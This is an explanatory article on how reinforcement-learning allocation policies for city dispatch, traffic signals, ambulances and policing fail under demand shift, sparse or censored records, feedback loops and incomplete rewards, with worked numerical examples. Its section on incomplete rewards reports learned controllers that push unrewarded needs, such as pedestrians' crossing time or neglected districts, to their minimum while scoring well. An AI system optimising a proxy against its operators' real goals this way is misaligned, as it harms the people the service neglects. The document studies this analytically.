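# Safety of reinforcement-learning allocation policies in cities

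## Learned allocation policies and where cities use them

An allocation policy is a rule for repeatedly deciding who or what gets a limited resource next. Cities have long used such rules, such as a fixed timetable for green lights at a junction or a taxi dispatcher's practice of always sending the nearest free car. Some cities, and some companies whose platforms cover whole cities, now use reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns part of the rule from experience. These learned policies choose which driver gets which passenger, which queue of cars gets the next green light, or which patient a health worker phones this week.

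Safety, for an allocation policy, covers physical harm, loss of service, and the systematic neglect of some people or places. Conflicting green lights cause crashes. A dispatch system that mispredicts demand leaves people without a ride or an ambulance. A rule with good average results can still neglect the same district for months.

### How a program learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program makes a decision, observes the result, and adjusts its later decisions to earn a higher total score. The *state* is the information the program has when it decides, such as a ride-hailing driver's location and the time of day. The *action* is the decision, such as giving that driver a particular trip. The *reward* is the number the program receives afterward, which serves as a proxy for the service's goal. Qin, Tang and colleagues report in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement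 Learning* that the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi uses the price of the trip as the reward, or zero if the driver stays idle.

To weigh a fare now against fares later, the program multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) interpret $\gamma$ as the chance that the process continues for another step. This gives an effective planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is ten steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. The *value function* is a learned estimate of the total discounted future reward from a given situation.

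Suppose one driver is free and two passengers are waiting. One wants to go to zone A for a fare of 10, the other to zone B for a fare of 14. Past trips suggest that a driver who ends up in zone A goes on to earn another 12 that day, against 6 in zone B. Without discounting, trip A is worth 10 + 12 = 22 and trip B is worth 14 + 6 = 20, so the policy picks A despite its lower fare. If later earnings are multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, the totals become $10 + 12\gamma$ and $14 + 6\gamma$, which are equal at $\gamma = 2/3$. The engineer who sets $\gamma$ can therefore determine which passenger waits, since the policy picks B for any value below 2/3.

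The 12 and the 6 come from repeated small corrections. After each trip from zone $s$ to zone $s'$ with fare $r$, the program updates its estimate $V(s)$ for the starting zone:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

If the estimate for the driver's current zone is 18, trip A is worth 4 more than expected (again without discounting). With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the estimate rises to 18.4. This correction depends on another estimate, the 12 for zone A. If that estimate is wrong, the error spreads to the estimates for every zone from which drivers travel to A.

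A program can learn in a simulator, where it can make millions of mistakes without harming anyone. Transport for Greater Manchester trains its traffic-signal software this way before putting it on real streets, according to an interview in CiTTi Magazine's *Green means go*. The drawback is that the program learns from a simulated city that never quite matches the real one. Qin and colleagues instead learned DiDi's values from records of real trips and idle driving, covering a month for example, and kept the simulator for comparing policies.

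Records also have a drawback, because they show only the consequences of decisions that somebody actually made. The delivery company DoorDash dealt with this by making some decisions at random to collect new records. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a first round of about two days in which the system chose at random in 0.5% of regions, followed by a second round that mixed random choices with those of a first trained policy.

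A system can also learn while in use. A later DiDi system, described in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022), starts its table of values at zero for every location and changes it as orders come in. Updates run every ten seconds, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026). Live learning follows a changing city most closely, but real passengers and drivers bear the consequences of its errors. Gazi and colleagues point out that when a system deals with people, the risk of harming, burdening or driving them away limits how much it can experiment.

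### What the learned part controls

Engineers connect a learned component to the rest of a service in roughly three ways, and the choice matters a good deal for safety because it determines how much damage a wrong estimate can do.

The most direct approach is to let a trained network make the decision. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a language model that reads a description of the traffic at a junction and picks the next signal phase, the set of lanes that get a green light together. They trained it first on 3,000 traffic scenarios with actions that human experts had approved or corrected, then on a simulated grid of sixteen junctions. The model cannot change the list of phases, and each phase allows only movements that do not conflict, so two crossing streams never get a green light together. However, it can still leave a side street waiting for a very long time unless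 some other rule prevents that. In ride-hailing, *GenMatch* (2026) takes a similar end-to-end approach to assigning orders and compares it online, in DiDi's international markets, with a conventional pipeline that ends in a separate matching program.

Dispatch systems more commonly use that conventional pipeline, which *RideGym* (2026) calls "learn-a-value-then-match". The platform pools open orders and free drivers for a few seconds, scores every possible pair, and runs an optimiser (here, an exact matching algorithm) to find the set of pairs with the highest total score. Each score is the fare plus the change in learned value between the driver's present zone and the destination, so only part of it comes from learning.

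In the example, a driver standing in a zone worth 18 scores 22 − 18 = 4 for trip A and 2 for trip B. Subtracting the 18 doesn't change which trip scores higher for that driver, but it can affect which driver gets a trip. A driver waiting in a poor zone worth 5 would score 17 for trip A. When free drivers outnumber orders, the optimiser therefore tends to assign orders to the drivers with worse prospects, which Qin and colleagues welcome as fairer.

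The eligibility rules and the rule that nobody gets two orders at once stay outside the learned part, as do the penalties that Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues add to the score for things like a long pickup distance. The optimiser cannot check the values it receives, so if the 12 for zone A is wrong, it still picks the assignment that scores best using that value.

DoorDash's policy has less to control. An existing optimiser assigns couriers to orders and balances fast delivery against batching, where one courier carries several orders. Each time the optimiser runs, the learned policy picks one of five multipliers, from 0.8 to 1.2, for each store's weight on speed. A multiplier of 1.0 reproduces the old system exactly. According to Wu and colleagues, the optimiser still enforces feasibility and makes the final assignment. A single bad choice can at most set one weight 20% too high or too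 low. This limits sudden failures more than slow ones, because the system makes hundreds of millions of these choices a day and the policy could pick 0.8 for the same store every evening.

Rawat finds the same caution across the deployed systems in the survey, most of which are outside city services. Companies use the learner only for a narrow component and keep the surrounding controller, ranker or optimiser. But much of the research literature tests policies that run the whole simulated environment, so results from one setting do not easily apply to the other.

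### Live uses and research uses

Learned allocation policies are most mature in ride and delivery dispatch. *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing* (Qin, Zhu and Ye, 2022) divides a platform's work into pricing, matching, routing, repositioning idle cars and pooling passengers, and researchers have tried reinforcement learning on all five. The public evidence of live use is strongest for matching, where DiDi, Lyft, Uber and DoorDash all run or have run learned components.

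Learned policies control traffic signals in a few live systems and have been tested in a very large number of simulation studies. Intelligent Transport's *Transport for Greater Manchester roll out AI controlled traffic junctions* (2020) reports that the British company VivaCity first controlled live signals in Greater Manchester in early 2020 and began controlling three neighbouring junctions in Salford that September. Zou and colleagues say that their model manages signals affecting more than 55,000 drivers a day, but that field deployment of reinforcement learning in this area remains rare. A Toronto study, which the US Department of Transportation summarises in *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026), is more typical. Its learned controller cut total time spent by up to 19% compared with the city's own signal plan, but only in simulation.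 *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11–32% less delay at one simulated intersection and notes that many earlier studies simplified the signal timings that real controllers use. At least one learned policy sets speed limits on a live road, Interstate 24 near Nashville.

Ambulance positioning means deciding where idle ambulances should wait for the next call. It seems well suited to reinforcement learning because sending one vehicle changes the cover for everyone else, but the work on it is still research, where a simulator can replay past emergency calls under different policies. Rawat's table of confirmed deployments includes no ambulance service, though this is weak evidence because the table also omits traffic signals, which are in live use. A better reason to expect slow adoption is that, according to Rawat, the uses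 that reach production involve frequent decisions, quick feedback, and small, reversible mistakes. Emergency calls are comparatively few, and the harm from a late ambulance can't be reversed.

Gazi and colleagues cite several recent clinical trials of health outreach in which reinforcement learning chose when to send messages to people's phones. Messages are cheap to send, so the main limit is how many the recipient will tolerate. Staff time is scarcer, and a maternal-health programme in India has used a learned policy to choose which mothers its workers call.

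### Three ways to fail

The first problem is that cities change. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it meets in use, such as a new road layout or a broken sensor. *Demand shift* is the part of it that concerns how many requests arrive, where, when and of what kind. Suppose zone A had a value of 12 because a factory's night shift went home by car, and the factory closes. The true value drops to 5. The policy still values trip A at 22 and keeps choosing it, but the trip now yields 15, while trip B would have yielded 20. A table that updates live will correct itself after some number of these trips, whereas a fixed one stays wrong until somebody retrains it. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) puts unexpected demand first among the obstacles to using learned signal control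 on real roads, and Wu and colleagues concede that the reliability of DoorDash's policy depends heavily on market conditions staying stable after launch.

*Reward misspecification* is a gap between the reward and the outcome that the service is meant to achieve. It can occur even when conditions in the city stay the same. DiDi's engineers saw a version of it before they used any learning. They could have scored each match by its price to raise drivers' income, but when orders outnumber drivers, an optimiser using that score serves the most expensive orders first. Qin and colleagues at DiDi rejected this approach partly because it would repeatedly ignore short trips. Somebody going six blocks to a clinic would wait even as drivers' measured income rose. Learning a value function from the same reward extends the planning horizon, but the reward still does not account for the passengers left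 waiting.

The last problem is *policy-made data*. The policy determines where drivers go, and therefore what it can learn about. Add a zone C to the example, with a fare of 12 and a learned value of 0, because the table started at zero and no driver has been there since. Trip C scores 12 against 22 for trip A, so the policy passes it over. If the true value of zone C is 15, trip C is worth 27 and is the best of the three, but no trip takes place that could reveal this. Qin and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of DiDi's early tables, which could not generalise to places and times that no driver had visited. They moved to a neural network, which fills such gaps by extrapolating from similar places. The resulting values are still guesses, though often better than zero. DoorDash's random choices address the problem more directly, but they make some decisions deliberately arbitrary.

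These failures also reinforce each other. If cars stop coming to zone C, people there may stop opening the app, which lowers the recorded demand. To anyone who later checks the policy against that record, sending no cars there will appear to have been correct.

### Guards and action masking

Engineers rarely rely on the learned policy alone to avoid forbidden decisions. *Action masking* removes forbidden choices before the policy makes its selection. For example, a traffic-signal policy might give three phases probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when the first is not yet allowed because the current green has not lasted its minimum time. The mask then sets the first probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4.

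A *guard* is a fixed rule outside the learned policy that blocks or corrects its output. Many signal cabinets contain a separate device that switches the junction to flashing lights if it detects conflicting greens, regardless of which software controls the signals. DiDi applies some of its business rules after the model produces its result. A guard may also return control to the *baseline controller*, the existing non-learned method that engineers compare a learned policy with. Rawat describes a building-cooling system that does this whenever it finds no safe action.

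A policy that trains with a mask learns to choose as well as it can among the permitted options. If a guard is added only after deployment, the policy can end up in situations that never occurred in training, because the guard overrides some of its decisions. However, operators can count how often the guard steps in, and a rising count is a useful warning that conditions have changed.

Both devices work best against harms that are visible in a single decision, such as two conflicting greens. Neglect of a district is harder to catch because it builds up over thousands of assignments, none of which breaks a rule. To stop it, a guard has to track information across decisions, for instance to force a match once a request has waited ten minutes, and someone has to think of that rule in advance.

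## Theory: why a changed city or an incomplete reward leads a policy astray

Theoretical work on reinforcement learning uses simplified cities of two or three zones to explain how allocation policies fail and, in a few cases, to put an upper bound on the loss. These small models show which losses to look for and why some of them do not appear in the data, but measuring how much real policies lose requires simulation and live tests.

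### Where a shift enters

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits each step of a policy's work into five parts and classifies a shift by the part that changes.

| Part that changes | City example |
|---|---|
| Starting conditions | A late concert leaves forty taxis at the stadium, so the morning begins with an unusual spread of cars. |
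| Dynamics (what follows from a decision) | A factory closes, and drivers who arrive in zone A no longer find passengers there. |
| Reward | The platform cuts its airport fares, so the same trip earns a smaller reward. |
| Observation | Dirt on a camera hides cyclists from the signal controller. |
| Execution | An engineer compresses the network to fit a cheaper roadside computer, and it now picks different phases in the same traffic. |

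*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark, adds two problems that can occur after the policy chooses an action. Something may alter the action before it takes effect, or the action may take effect late. A driver declining an assigned trip would be an example of the first, and a traffic signal changing three seconds late would be an example of the second.

Demand shift is mostly a change in dynamics, because the requests that arrive next are part of what follows a decision. It can also change the starting conditions, for instance when a queue forms before the controller switches on. An ordinary rush hour is not a shift if the training data included rush hours, however different it looks from midnight.

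The classification matters because a good result for one part does not carry over to the others. Wibowo and colleagues compared three learning methods in small grid worlds and examined published benchmarks. No single method did best under every kind of change, and none of the studies they selected tested a change in observation or execution. So a claim that a controller is "robust to distribution shift" means little unless we know which parts changed in the test.

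Two shifts can also hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case with a mirrored camera, which can easily be adapted to a junction. In the junction version, 70% of cars arrive from the north at first. Then the proportions reverse, and in the same week a technician swaps two detector cables. The detector data still show 70% from the north, so the controller gives long greens to the quieter road. Comparing this week's counts with last year's would not reveal the fault, which would show only in how the queues respond to the greens.

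### A wrong value, one decision at a time

After the factory closes and zone A's value falls from 12 to 5, the policy loses 5 each time it picks trip A over trip B. A platform that makes 200 such decisions a day loses 1,000 a day until somebody retrains the policy.

An error in the value does not always lead to a worse choice. If the value of zone A had fallen only to 11, trip A would still be the better choice, at 21 against 20. That changes only when the value drops below 10. The effect of an error therefore depends on how close the alternatives are, so a policy with badly wrong values can lose nothing while one with slightly wrong values loses on every decision.

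A live table recovers faster with a larger step size. If every driver who sets out from zone A now earns exactly 5, a step size of 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining error with each correction. After three corrections the estimate is 10.1 and the policy still prefers A. After the fourth it is 9.6 and the policy switches. With a step size of 0.01, the switch takes 34 corrections. Engineers still have a reason to choose the smaller step, because it keeps one unusual evening from changing the table much.

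The policy recovers much less well when a zone improves. Suppose zone A stays the same and zone B's value rises from 6 to 13, perhaps because a hospital opens there. Trip B now yields 27 and trip A yields 22, so the policy again loses 5 per decision. But, as with the unvisited zone C, the policy keeps its old estimate of 6 unless drivers reach zone B for some other reason. Live learning corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates, so cars leave a declining district quickly but may take a long time to reach a growing one.

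### A ceiling on the error

The *simulation lemma*, a standard result, bounds how much a policy's value can change when the city's dynamics change. Suppose a fixed policy has discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Let $P(s'|s)$ be the probability of moving from situation $s$ to $s'$ before the change, and $\hat P(s'|s)$ the probability afterwards. The L1 change, $\varepsilon$, is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities over all $s'$, taken at the starting situation $s$ where that sum is largest. If, out of every hundred drivers, five who used to end up in zone A now end up in zone D, the probability of A falls by 0.05 and that of D rises by 0.05, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

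The value of a situation is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what comes next:

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\,V(s')$$

Subtracting the same equation for the changed city leaves two terms:

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big]$$

Call the largest gap between old and new values $\Delta$. The second term is an average of such gaps, so it is at most $\gamma\Delta$. For the first term, note that the changes in probability sum to zero, which means that subtracting a constant from every $V(s')$ makes no difference. Values lie between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than $R_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$, and the first term is then at most $\gamma\varepsilon R_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$. Putting the two together and solving for $\Delta$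 gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the limit is 4.5 and the highest possible value is 10. Redirecting one driver in twenty could in principle lower a policy's value from 10 to 5.5.

This is a worst case, and a pessimistic one even as worst cases go. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the derivation lets the same error recur at every step as if none of the probability had already gone astray, so that it eventually misplaces more than all of it. They track how much the old and new cities still overlap after each step, and for rewards between 0 and 1 and unchanged reward rules they obtain

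$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

For the same numbers, this limit is 3.1. No smaller limit holds in general, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches this one. It has two situations, one with a reward of 1 at every step and one with no reward, and before the change nobody leaves either. After the change, 5% of those in the good situation move to the bad one at each step and never return. A city would come close to this if drivers steadily moved into a district where they found no fares and couldn't leave. Real drivers do leave, and if the redirected drivers end up somewhere just as good, the loss is zero.

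The formula is most useful for showing how the planning horizon affects exposure. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same 5% leak can reduce the policy's value by up to 83 out of a possible 100. (The older bound gives 495, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum possible loss.) Lobel and Parr also show that, in the new city, the best policy for the old city falls short of the best policy for the new one by at most twice the limit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better analysis will not shrink these numbers much further, and that the gains must come from how engineers fit the simulator. None of this yields a safety figure before launch, because $\varepsilon$ describes a change that has not happened yet.

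### Choices with few records behind them

The bound compares two cities and assumes perfect knowledge of the first. In practice, that knowledge comes from records, which are sparse for areas where dispatchers seldom sent anyone. Suppose three outlying zones are each worth 10, but their estimated values are 7, 10 and 13. The estimates are right on average, but a policy that picks the highest one will choose the zone estimated at 13, which is 3 too high.

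Some learning methods then spread this error. In Q-learning, a common method, the program estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and updates it toward a target that contains a maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the highest estimated value may belong to an action that nobody took in that situation. The inflated estimate then affects the estimates for every situation that leads to that one.

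In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two programs to control a simulated hopping robot. The first learned by trial and error for a million steps. The second learned from the same steps at the same time, with the same algorithm, but its own choices never took effect. It did worse in every trial, and its value estimates became unstable. In another run, the records came from an expert, and the learner soon chose actions that the expert had never taken and failed to learn the task. A program that learns only from a fixed set of records can't try an action it overrates, get a poor result and lower its estimate, as a program that acts for itself would.

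The effect may not be the same size in dispatch, because a dispatcher has a limited number of zones while a robot's joints allow a continuous range of movements. The form of the update also matters. DiDi-style dispatch updates zone values by averaging what drivers went on to earn, without taking a maximum. The optimism enters at the matching stage instead, because the optimiser selects the pairs with the highest scores, and these tend to be overrated.

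The usual remedy is pessimism, which Rawat describes as subtracting a penalty from each estimate, large where data are scarce and small where they are plentiful. An outlying zone with an estimate of 13 and a penalty of 4 then scores 9 and ranks below a well-documented zone with an estimate of 10 and a penalty of 0.5, which scores 9.5. Fujimoto and colleagues get a similar effect by restricting the program to actions that resemble those in the records.

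Both remedies guard against unexpectedly bad results by favouring what earlier dispatchers did. A district that used to get few cars has few records, so it receives a large penalty and continues to get few cars. Rawat notes that the guarantee for the pessimistic method depends on the records covering the situations that the best policy would visit. If the best policy would serve a district that nobody has served, the guarantee does not apply there.

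### Demand that never enters the records

Unmet demand can be missing from records that look complete, which makes it harder to notice than thin data. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) gives the example of a service with 100 bikes that records 100 hires, when the true demand might have been 100 or 300. Statisticians call such data *censored*, here because the record holds only the smaller of supply and demand. *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025) observes that many studies of shared bikes and scooters still treat such records as demand.

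Censoring creates a feedback loop when the operator sets supply from past records. Suppose 8, 10 or 12 people want a bike at a station, each on a third of evenings. The operator starts with 10 bikes and afterwards supplies the recorded average. The first records show 8, 10 and 10, an average of 9.3. With 9.3 bikes the average falls to 8.9, then to 8.6, and it keeps falling toward 8. At that point a fifth of the people who want a bike go without, but the forecast appears perfect because the record shows demand of exactly 8 every evening.

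Researchers on stock control call this a spiral-down. In a simulation with retail data, *Tobit Exponential Smoothing* (2024) found that ordinary forecasts matched true demand for the five weeks when the shop had stock to spare, then began to drift after the first day it sold out. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) fairly objects that a competent stock manager would step in rather than follow the forecasts down like this. That objection is weaker for an automated allocation policy, because nobody reviews each of its decisions.

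A shop can find out its true demand by overstocking for a while. Jiang, Sun and Shen (2025), in *Spatial Supply Repositioning with Censored Demand Data*, explain why a vehicle-sharing service usually can't. Its fleet is fixed, so putting extra cars in one place leaves fewer elsewhere, and a shortage in one district may result from trips that began across town. The paper proves that its algorithm can still learn good target numbers of vehicles for each location, with an average loss per period that shrinks toward zero. However, going from 10 locations to 100 raises the proven limit on total loss by a factor of about 300.

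Statistical corrections for censoring can make demand estimates less accurate. *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) covers the case where people who find a bike station empty walk to the next one, so their hires inflate that station's record. In a test on four New York stations with simulated shortages, a standard correction that ignored this spillover estimated past demand less accurately than no correction.

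Censoring is a smaller problem in ride-hailing than in bike hire, because the app records a request even when no driver takes it. However, it does not record demand from people who have given up opening it.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Censoring removes demand from the record where supply is short, but sending a resource somewhere can also add to the record of need there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this effect in police patrols. Software such as PredPol uses past incidents to predict where crime will occur, the department sends officers there, and whatever they find goes back into the data.

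The model represents a police department's belief about where crime happens as the mix of red and black balls in an urn, with one colour for each of two districts. Every day the department draws a ball at random and sends its one officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the department puts the ball back along with another of the same colour. If not, it just puts the ball back.

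If both districts have the same crime rate, the mix of colours in the urn settles at a random proportion rather than the desired half and half. The odds of each proportion depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The department never learns that the districts are alike, because it collects evidence from each one in proportion to how much crime it already believes is there.

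With unequal rates the result is more extreme. Let an officer find crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B, and start with equal numbers of balls. District B then receives 0.11/0.21, or 52.4%, of the new balls, so its share rises. Once its share is 60%, it receives

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.11}{0.6 \times 0.11 + 0.4 \times 0.10} = 62.3\%$$

of the new ones. The proportion of new balls always exceeds the present share, so the share keeps climbing. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to district B with probability 1, over a difference of one percentage point.

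Most of the assumptions favor the software. Officers find crime at exactly the true rate, with no bias in whom they stop. The department picks districts in proportion to its crime counts, whereas a policy that always chose the highest count would keep choosing the same district from the first day. The assumption that only crimes found by patrols enter the data counts against the software, because residents also report crimes.

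Reports greatly reduce the error in this model. Ensign and colleagues took drug-use estimates for two neighbourhoods in Oakland, California, where the correct division would send 56.7% of patrols to the first. With patrol discoveries alone, the simulated department ended up sending all its patrols there. Their formula for the case where reports and discoveries count equally gives about 60%, which is still too high but much closer. The comparison suggests that runaway feedback is most dangerous for services that find need only by going to look, such as building inspections, and milder where people ask for help. The comparison assumes that people report at the same rate however the service treats them.

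The proposed correction is to discard records in proportion to how often patrols visit each district. If officers go to district A on 90% of days and district B on 10%, the department keeps a discovery from A with probability 0.1 and one from B with probability 0.9. The department then adds records from A at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times A's crime rate, and records from B at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times B's crime rate. The visit frequencies cancel out, so the urn converges to the true proportions. An equivalent method keeps every record but gives it less weight the more often patrols visit its district.

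When Ensign and colleagues applied the filter to a simulation of PredPol itself, without changing its internals, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio. In the 90/10 case, the filter discards 82% of discoveries if crime rates are equal. It also requires some visits to every district, because reweighting can't make up for a complete lack of records. Ensign and colleagues say the correction might fail if reported and discovered crime don't follow the true rates, and they cite considerable evidence that reporting is skewed by area and type of crime.

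### What an incomplete reward does

In the failures described so far, the reward measured the right thing. A signal controller's reward might instead be the negative of the total delay to vehicles. Suppose five people are waiting to cross. The pedestrian phase, which stops traffic so that they can walk, delays vehicles by 300 seconds in total and saves the pedestrians 200 seconds, or 40 each.

With a vehicle-only reward, serving the five pedestrians scores −300 and ignoring them scores 0, so the controller never serves the pedestrian phase. More training won't help, because ignoring pedestrians maximizes the reward the engineers specified. If they give pedestrian time a weight $w$, the score for serving becomes $200w - 300$, which is positive only when $w$ exceeds 1.5. If a pedestrian's second counts the same as a driver's ($w = 1$), the score is −100, and the controller still doesn't serve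 them.

The right weight also depends on the situation. In rush hour, if the phase adds 900 seconds of vehicle delay, the same five people need a weight above 4.5. On a quiet evening, with one person waiting and the same 300 seconds of vehicle delay, the weight must exceed 7.5. With a weight of 2, the policy would serve groups of four or more that evening but leave a lone pedestrian waiting.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the vehicle-only result. In their model, several attributes that people care about compete for a limited resource, and the reward counts only some of them. If the optimisation converges, every attribute that the reward omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the program could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a counted attribute, and score higher. At a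 junction, the resource is green time, and the minimum is whatever crossing time a fixed rule guarantees.

They also work out when the harm has no limit. Roughly, this happens when people cannot be compensated indefinitely for losses in the omitted attribute and nothing stops that attribute from falling further. In their example of a content-recommendation system, overall benefit rises at first, levels off and then drops as the program keeps reducing the attributes that the reward omits, so a trial that ended during the rise would look successful.

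The theorem assumes that the attributes compete. Some attributes left out of a reward improve anyway. For example, smoother traffic usually means less exhaust, even if the controller isn't rewarded for clean air. The theorem also assumes that the program eventually finds the best possible score. A weak learner may stop improving while pedestrians still get some green time by accident, and a better algorithm with the same reward would then treat them worse.

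### Weights against constraints

Choosing a weight sets an exchange rate between one person's time and another's, whereas a constraint states a requirement, such as a maximum wait, and lets the policy optimise whatever remains. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use a very small example to show that not every constraint has a matching weight.

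In city terms, suppose a mobile clinic moves between a depot and two districts. It must spend at least a third of its time in each district, and the operator wants it at the depot the rest of the time. From the depot it must go to one of the districts, and from a district it can stay or return to the depot. Choosing between the two options by coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the clinic then spends a third of its time in each place.

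If the clinic earns a reward of 1 per hour at the depot and a fixed weight per hour in each district, no choice of weights guarantees the required shares. If one district has the higher weight, the clinic gains nothing by visiting the other. If the weights are equal and above 1, it stays in whichever district it reaches first. If they are equal and below 1, it returns to the depot after every visit, spends half its time there, and leaves the districts a quarter each at best. If both are exactly 1, every schedule earns the same, including one that skips a district. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020), on lane changes in automated driving, also finds that a weighted sum can produce a worse policy than the best one that meets the constraints.

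Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by adjusting the weights while the system runs. A district's weight rises when visits are below the target and falls when they are above it. They prove that the long-run shares then meet the targets and that the remaining reward comes close to the best possible. However, the weights never settle, and an operator who froze them at the end of a trial would lose the guarantee. The proof also requires that some policy can exceed all the targets. If emergency calls double and no arrangement of ambulances can reach every district in time, the weights keep rising, and someone has to decide which target to relax.

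These constraints apply to long-run averages, so a district could go without the clinic for weeks and still receive its one-third share over the year. A guarantee to each individual, such as a maximum wait of 90 seconds at a crossing, requires a fixed rule that acts on every decision, in practice a mask or a guard.

The constraints a policy learns also hold only under the conditions it was trained in. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight constraint-respecting algorithms to manage blood sugar in simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their safety limits on the training patients frequently broke them on new ones. Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that predicts how each proposed action will affect the current patient and steers the policy away from actions that look dangerous. For two of the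 strongest algorithms, this raised the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14%. Traffic is very different from diabetes, but the lesson plausibly applies to cities too. A waiting-time limit that a policy learned from one district's demand may not hold in another, and checking each action before it is taken can recover part of the protection.

### Retraining and robust training

Ordinary engineering arguably solves most of these problems. Retraining after the factory closes replaces the 12 with a 5. If a reward omits pedestrians, engineers can add them and train again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, regularly revising the reward can make people better off, while never revising it leaves them worse off. Occasional random decisions provide records from neglected zones. When changes come too fast for retraining, engineers can train the policy in advance on many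 versions of the city.

Even nightly retraining takes time to correct a policy. Suppose the program averages earnings over the last 30 days, with equal traffic each day. After the factory closes, the estimate for zone A falls from 12 toward 5 as new days replace old ones, dropping below 10 only on the ninth day. With a 180-day window, which Ensign and colleagues used in their PredPol simulation, the policy would keep choosing zone A for 51 days. With a shorter window, the estimate adjusts faster, but a holiday week distorts it more. For a one-day event such as a cup final, retraining always comes too late. Revising a reward requires someone to measure what it left out.

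Another difficulty is that the policy changes the city it learns from. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly to each new version, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends the analysis to environments that take time to respond. A policy is stable in this sense if it suits the city it has shaped. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that such a policy can be worse than another that would have shaped the city differently. For example, if residents have stopped using the service because no cars came, sending cars for six months might win them back and earn more overall, but retraining on the existing records never compares that option with the current policy.

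Robust training looks for the policy with the best result under the worst conditions in a chosen set. If the set contains every future in which zone A is worth between 5 and 12, trip A yields 15 in the worst case, so the robust policy always picks trip B, which yields a certain 20. Per decision, that is 5 more than trip A would yield if the factory closes, and 2 less for as long as it stays open. The robust policy therefore does better on average only if the chance of closure is above 2 in 7, about 29%. A wider set of futures makes the policy more cautious, and passengers get worse service on every normal day.

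The set must also include the conditions that actually occur. The engineers had only thought to vary zone A. If a bridge closes and zone B becomes worthless while the factory keeps running, trip B yields 14, compared with 22 for the alternative, and the robust policy loses 8 per decision.

Evidence on how far robust training helps comes mainly from simulated robots and vehicles. Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones under 220 kinds of disturbance. The robust methods did better at every level of severity, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. Methods did not reliably perform best under the kind of shift they were designed for. When several shifts occurred together, the strongest method that learns by acting and the strongest that learns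 from records both fell below half their normal score. A flood could cause several shifts at once in a city by closing roads, moving demand and disabling detectors.

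## Simulation: policies under demand they were not trained on

Nearly all the evidence on how learned signal and ambulance policies perform when demand changes comes from simulators, so it applies to a real city only to the extent that the simulated drivers behave like that city's drivers.

### How a traffic or dispatch simulator works

Most of the signal studies use SUMO, an open-source *microscopic* simulator, meaning it moves each vehicle separately. The engineer lays out the lanes and sets an average number of cars per hour for each route, and the program releases cars at random around that average. At each step, often one second, one rule sets each car's speed from the gap to the car in front, and another determines whether it changes lane. The learned policy picks a signal phase every few seconds.

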